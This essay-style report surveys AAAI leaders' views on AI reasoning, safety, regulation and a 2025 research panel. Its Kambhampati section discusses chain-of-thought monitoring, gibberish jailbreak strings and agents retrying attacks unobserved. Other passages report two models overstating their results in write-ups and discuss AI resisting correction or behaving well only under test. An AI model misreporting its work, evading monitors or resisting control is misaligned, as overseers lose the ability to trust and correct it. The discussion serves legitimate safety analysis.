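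### Why he does not read the intermediate text as thought

Reasoning models often produce pages of text before an answer, with phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha". Many researchers call this a chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues object to the name and prefer "intermediate tokens", tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They criticise works that describe models as thinking, including *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study of GPT-4 that Horvitz co-wrote. They thank Dietterich for his feedback on their ideas.

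They begin with how developers train these models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained R1 on problems whose answers a program could check. The model generated intermediate text and an answer, the program checked the answer, and training made sequences with correct answers more likely. This process never checked whether the intermediate text was valid, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be.

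The group tested this on small models, whose text is easy to check. They trained the models on mazes and the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve them, so a program could check whether each step a model wrote was a valid A* step. Valid steps were only loosely related to correct answers. The researchers then paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. Models trained on these swapped steps did as well as before or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that the consistency of the steps mattered more than their meaning.

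The length of a model's output was also a poor sign of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long sequences and still failed when there were no walls between start and goal. Some cognitive scientists have reported that models write more on problems that take people more thought. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that in their own models such a correlation broke down on unfamiliar problems.

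They suggest that the text may work as an addition the model makes to its own prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, then A helps whenever P(correct answer | T and A) is greater than P(correct answer | T). This can be true even if no person can understand A. As an example, they point to jailbreaks in which strings of gibberish get a model to ignore its restrictions.

This matters for safety because some researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading what models write before they act. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues called such monitoring a "new and fragile" opportunity and asked developers to preserve it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the report on the maze experiments, calls it "unwise" to rely on intermediate tokens for safety monitoring in critical settings without better evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations. Kambhampati and colleagues would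 rather have third parties verify the models' answers and decisions.

There is strong evidence that sensible-looking intermediate text should not be taken as reassurance. In a further study by the group, participants who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the intermediate text or a summary of it. The evidence against treating the text as a warning is weaker. If a model writes that it intends to disable a safeguard, an overseer has reason to stop it and investigate, even though harmless text would not prove that the model is safe. The maze models are also tiny compared with commercial systems, and the researchers deliberately trained some of them on meaningless steps. Kambhampati accepts that intermediate text can have an interpretable meaning, but he objects to relying on it.

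Researchers disagree about whether developers should keep a model's intermediate tokens readable. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise these tokens purely for accuracy, even if they no longer resemble language. They note that when DeepSeek retrained an early version of R1 to stop mixing English and Chinese, its accuracy fell. Researchers who rely on monitoring would lose one of the few ways to notice a model planning something harmful. Kambhampati thinks they would lose little, because the text may not show what the model is actually doing, but if he is wrong, the loss would be hard to reverse.

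### The mathematics of 2026

Results since May 2026 have seriously challenged the idea of approximate retrieval. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July, people using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In November, Anthropic published four papers presenting lattice cryptography results that an internal Claude model had found. The proofs are machine-checked, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

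No model could have retrieved these results, because nobody had found them before. Kambhampati's 2026 version of the position paper does not discuss them, but its account of training suggests a reply. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and developers have used verifiers to train reasoning models. In the paper's terms, this training compiles the verifier's signal into the model. Pairing a model with a proof checker also closely resembles LLM-Modulo, so he could fairly count machine-checked mathematics as a success for his design.

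The reply does not justify the stronger description of LLMs as n-gram models on steroids. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Checking candidates does not produce good ones, so the system that proposed this one must have narrowed the search a great deal. If that does not count as reasoning, then saying the system cannot reason no longer implies a limit on what it can discover.

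Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to him. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The results show that success in mathematics need not carry over to research where each check is an expensive experiment, but they hardly show that the models cannot reason, since most human researchers would presumably fail such a test too. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is the gap between form and content that Kambhampati described in 2023.

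Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "reason". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed why AI does not think or reason as people do and how to measure machine cognition better. Kambhampati's main argument in the position paper is about whether the written steps lead logically to the answer, and does not depend on whether the model reasons like a person. A model could fail that test and still produce a correct proof that nobody had found before.

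### Whether a system must reason to be dangerous

Several of the harms that worry Kambhampati require no reasoning. Disinformation works if people believe it, and an LLM can write it fluently without being able to tell whether it is true. On Voices in AI he said that "stupid autonomy" in weapons worried him much more than adding intelligence to already autonomous systems, since some decisions come too fast for a person to have real control over them. Dietterich and Horvitz similarly remarked in 2015 that a system with enough access need not be very intelligent to pose risks.

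The point is more pressing for agents. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the text a model writes for itself from its calls to outside tools, which commit it to actions it may not be able to undo. An error in the intermediate text may do no harm if the final answer is right, but a mistaken command that deletes a company's records does damage even if the agent later corrects its plan.

Loss of control is different, because a system that resists correction would probably need long plans that work in unfamiliar conditions. If LLMs really plan badly, that is some reassurance, but only about a model working alone. LLM-Modulo is itself a method for getting reliable plans from a model that proposes unreliable ones. In some settings, nobody even has to build a verifier. An agent trying to break into a computer, for example, learns at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. Bad planning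 protects people best when a failed attempt would expose the system, and much less when the system can easily keep trying unobserved.

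## Ethics, regulation and research priorities: Gil and Rossi

Kambhampati's worries about disinformation and careless autonomy are similar to those in the AAAI leaders' letter of spring 2023 (AAAI's copy gives no day or month). Its nineteen signatories called the letter "a balanced perspective" on managing progress in AI. Rossi, then AAAI president, is listed first.

The signatories began with AI's benefits, such as its use in thousands of daily cancer screenings and its success in revealing protein structures. They then named five concerns: errors, bias, privacy, bad actors and jobs. They asked governments to make sure scientists could afford research on large models, support work on AI's social effects, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and thwart criminal uses. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models and share information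 about their work on safety, reliability and fairness. They also encouraged AAAI to expand its work on safety and ethics, including research on "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

The AAAI letter comes closest to the subject of Horvitz's 2009 panel with the phrase "longer-term effects." It does not mention extinction or a pause. Selman signed the pause letter in 2023, and he and Horvitz both signed the extinction statement, so the AAAI letter is better evidence of what nineteen people could agree on than of everything each of them believed.

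AAAI's leaders also wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, whereas the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop developers from training more powerful models. Rules on applications make sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, because the same model may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. They would do less about a developer that uses a powerful model internally to build the next one, as Anthropic now does, because there may be no product to regulate until late in the process.

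### Gil's research roadmap

Yolanda Gil, president from 2018 to 2020, has spoken mostly about what AI research should do next. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States, asked AAAI to lead a long-term plan for the field. Gil and Selman, then president-elect, designed three workshops that led to *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019).

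Gil described its main goals to Dawson (2019), in *Glimpsing into the Future of AI*. Researchers needed to combine abilities that existed only in separate machines, such as robots that vacuumed and programs that talked. They also needed systems that could communicate reliably when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Gil also wanted "self-aware learning", in which a system would detect when it had seen too few examples to rely on what it had learned. That goal is close to Dietterich's work on machines that model their own competence, and achieving it would make AI safer as well as more capable.

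Gil thought progress would be very slow without public investment on the scale of the Human Genome Project or LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. The roadmap therefore recommended research centres that would bring many universities together for decades.

When asked whether people were right to worry about AI, Gil replied, "My first concern is the humans who deploy and operate AI systems". She said many organisations were using AI without any safety engineering or thought about the ethics of that particular use, and the roadmap recommended new degrees and careers in both fields. She thought the greatest myth about AI was that systems understand people, and said users were quick to imagine that a program understood them "just because it said 'hello'".

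Her own research is on AI for scientific discovery, and she devoted her presidential address to whether AI would write scientific papers. She has also worked on the AI Index, part of Horvitz's Stanford study. She told Dawson she dreamed that within twenty years a scientist would arrive in the morning and hear about interesting results an AI system had worked on overnight. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that twenty years was a cautious estimate.

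Gil appears to have made no public statement about extinction or about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. *AI's Promise and Peril* (Gruet, 2025) reports that she moderated a discussion of AI's opportunities and dangers in October 2025, but moderating it doesn't show her own view. Her 2019 remark about deployers doesn't rule out concern about the machines, because she was only ranking her concerns.

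### Rossi's work at IBM

Francesca Rossi told an Italian parliamentary inquiry that she had worked in AI research for about 35 years, 25 of them at universities in Pisa and Padua (Rossi 2023, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale*). A year among scholars of the arts and humanities at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute prompted her interest in ethics, according to IBM's *Francesca Rossi*. She joined IBM in 2015. She is now its global leader for responsible AI and AI governance and co-chairs its Responsible Tech board, according to SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi*, a 2026 conference profile.

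The co-chair of an ethics board can raise ethical objections with senior people, but the title doesn't show how much influence those objections have. To judge the board, an outsider would need to know how early it sees a project, whether it can reject one that managers expect to sell, and how often it has done so.

IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi* lists constraint reasoning, preferences and value alignment among her research fields. Constraints rule out some options, and preferences help rank those that remain. Value alignment means getting AI systems to act on goals and limits that people endorse.

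The self-driving car that Dietterich and Horvitz imagined shows why the difference matters. Suppose its designer treats danger to pedestrians as one cost among others, so that the car picks the route with the lowest value of

time + w × risk,

where w is the weight that the designer gives to risk. However large w is, a big enough saving in time will justify some extra danger. If the designer instead tells the car to minimise time among routes whose risk stays below a fixed limit, no saving in time can buy a breach of the limit. But somebody still has to choose the limit and measure the risk correctly. Somebody also has to think of the constraint in the first place, which is where the designer of the hurrying car went wrong.

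Rossi has also worked on a project called "Thinking Fast and Slow", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick intuition and slower deliberation. In *Beyond big models*, she told Brodsky that a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component, which follows explicit rules, could check whether the answer makes logical sense. This closely resembles Kambhampati's pairing of a model with a verifier, and both approaches are only as reliable as the rules they check against.

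### Rossi on superintelligence

In January 2017 Rossi attended the Beneficial AI conference, which produced the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for developing AI. She praised its mix of disciplines in an interview with Conn (2017), *Francesca Rossi Interview*. She considered value alignment "a big technical challenge" and agreed with the computer scientist Toby Walsh that it was already a problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's transcript, she said people needed to solve it "right now", and not because they expected "some sort of superintelligence".

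Rossi gave a reason for alignment research that people can accept whatever they expect of the future, which is useful because researchers disagree so widely about it. She did not claim that superintelligence was impossible or would be safe. The drawback of starting from present systems is that researchers may study only the failures those systems already show.

After her presidency ended in 2025, Rossi told Brodsky that models would need "to truly understand, not just predict" to get anywhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. She pointed out that some models solved mathematics problems at the level of an Olympiad gold medallist yet failed at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do. She was also wary of the term AGI because people use it to mean different things. If it implied replacing people, she preferred AI that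 would "augment human intelligence, not replace it".

That last remark describes a goal for developers and doesn't predict what they will build. A company can intend to augment its customers' intelligence and still produce a system that replaces them or that they cannot control. Rossi's argument about understanding is a forecast of how AI will reach human level, but it leaves open what people should do if that happens.

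### What researchers told AAAI in 2025

In summer 2024 Rossi recruited a panel of 24 researchers to assess the state of the field. Of the nine presidents from Horvitz to Rossi, all but Pollack and Veloso took part. The panel covered seventeen topics and surveyed AAAI's community. It held monthly calls, met for a full day in January 2025 and published its report that March (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents volunteered and could choose which topics to answer questions about, so the results may not represent the whole field.

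The finding that drew the most attention was that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Company leaders were more optimistic. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AGI could come as early as 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gave the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents, but it may describe fewer people, since only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies.

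Someone can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still worry about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, signed the 2023 pause letter. He also told Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. The survey question was only about scaling, and other methods might lead to AGI. The respondents also answered before the mathematical discoveries of 2026, which don't prove them wrong because developers had improved their training methods as well as enlarging their models. For safety, though, it matters little whether a system became capable through better training or greater size.

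Seventy per cent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought that any AGI developed by private companies should be under public control, The Decoder reported. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), some of those who opposed a pause thought it would be unenforceable, so they could still support one that worked. Designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ranked above pursuing AGI directly for 77% of respondents, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post.

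Seventy-nine per cent of respondents said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality, which could mean that people overestimate AI or underestimate it. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter on perceptions, took the result as a warning against hype. But Henry Kautz, the former president who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems and that perception lagged a year or two behind the technology.

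### The panel's chapter on safety

Russell and Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They set out the argument for loss of control that the 2009 report had dismissed without discussing. The argument is that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, as in the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. AI systems are therefore very likely to pursue objectives that differ from ours, and if they are more capable than we are, we could not stop them. Almost any objective also gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

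The weakest step in the argument is the claim "very likely". A system with a small task and a deadline may gain nothing from surviving or collecting resources, so the likelihood depends largely on what developers ask for and what training produces. But Conitzer and Russell had evidence that developers could not yet rely on getting what they asked for. They judged current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and listed identifying the early warning signs of AI escaping human control as an open research question.

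They also explained why the field had avoided the subject for so long. AI had gone through several "winters", when it lost funding and respect after researchers promised too much. Those who remained learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers. This habit is a more mundane explanation for the 2009 panel's comfort than any technical argument, and it suggests that the field's scepticism was partly a matter of professional custom.

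Most of the chapter's examples are harms that have already happened. Scammers change their faces during live video calls with their victims. Researchers found that they could generate highly toxic molecules just by flipping the sign in a system meant to avoid them. The division between ethics and safety fits cases like this poorly, because a useful tool became dangerous without becoming more capable.

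Survey respondents' ethical concerns were also mostly about the present. Misinformation was the most common, at 75%, followed by privacy at 59% and responsibility at 49%. Majorities supported each of education, technical research and regulation as ways to make AI safer, and 56% wanted more coordination between researchers working on immediate harms and those working on long-term risks. About a third of the respondents probably answered this part of the survey, since nearly all its percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160.

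### Whether work on present harms prepares for later ones

Critics of the 2023 letter's emphasis can point out that its five concerns involve systems people can still switch off. An engineer who finds bias in a hiring program can retrain it without the program resisting. A system that resisted correction, or behaved well only during tests, would need different methods, and researchers who wait for an example before developing them may be too late. Gil and Rossi have both supported research that would help with unforeseen failures, but neither has set out a plan for this kind.

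Other critics think long-term risk already gets too much attention. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that fears of existential risk have done as much as anything to speed up the industry, because they make AI seem supremely capable. Conitzer and Russell doubted that companies benefit from the idea that their technology will end humanity. They accepted that immediate harms deserve attention and warned that a sense of inevitability could prevent any effective response. AI Now may be right about how these fears affect investment, but that would not show that the fears are mistaken.

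The best defence of Rossi's approach is that safeguards take time to build. Regulators need staff who understand AI, companies need procedures for stopping a release, and outside researchers need access to the models. Work on privacy or bias can supply all of these before anyone needs them for something worse. The 2023 letter's request for access to company models therefore looks especially useful. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 only because the company let METR's staff in, and Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see.

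The defence is less convincing for technical methods. Fixed limits on what a system may do, and programs that check its output, would be useful at any level of capability, provided that the system cannot get around them. Fairness tests on a loan program don't teach researchers how to prevent that, because the program does not act to evade them. This harder problem needs direct research, which the panel calls for in its safety chapter alongside research on present harms.

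Company ethics boards are also weak because they answer to their employer. Directors who create a board can overrule or close it, and its members may hesitate to block a product that their colleagues' jobs depend on. Conitzer and Russell thought universities had a natural role here because they have no duty to shareholders, but the leading models are too expensive for universities to build. They asked whether partnerships with industry would solve this or create too large a conflict of interest.

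Rossi led AAAI and its panel while working for IBM, so the question applies to her as well. The panel's report shows little sign of corporate caution. It includes both the argument that people could lose control of AI and the view that regulation has not kept up. A board inside IBM can see plans that outsiders cannot and object before a product exists. This protects the public only if IBM lets the board reject work that the company wants to do.
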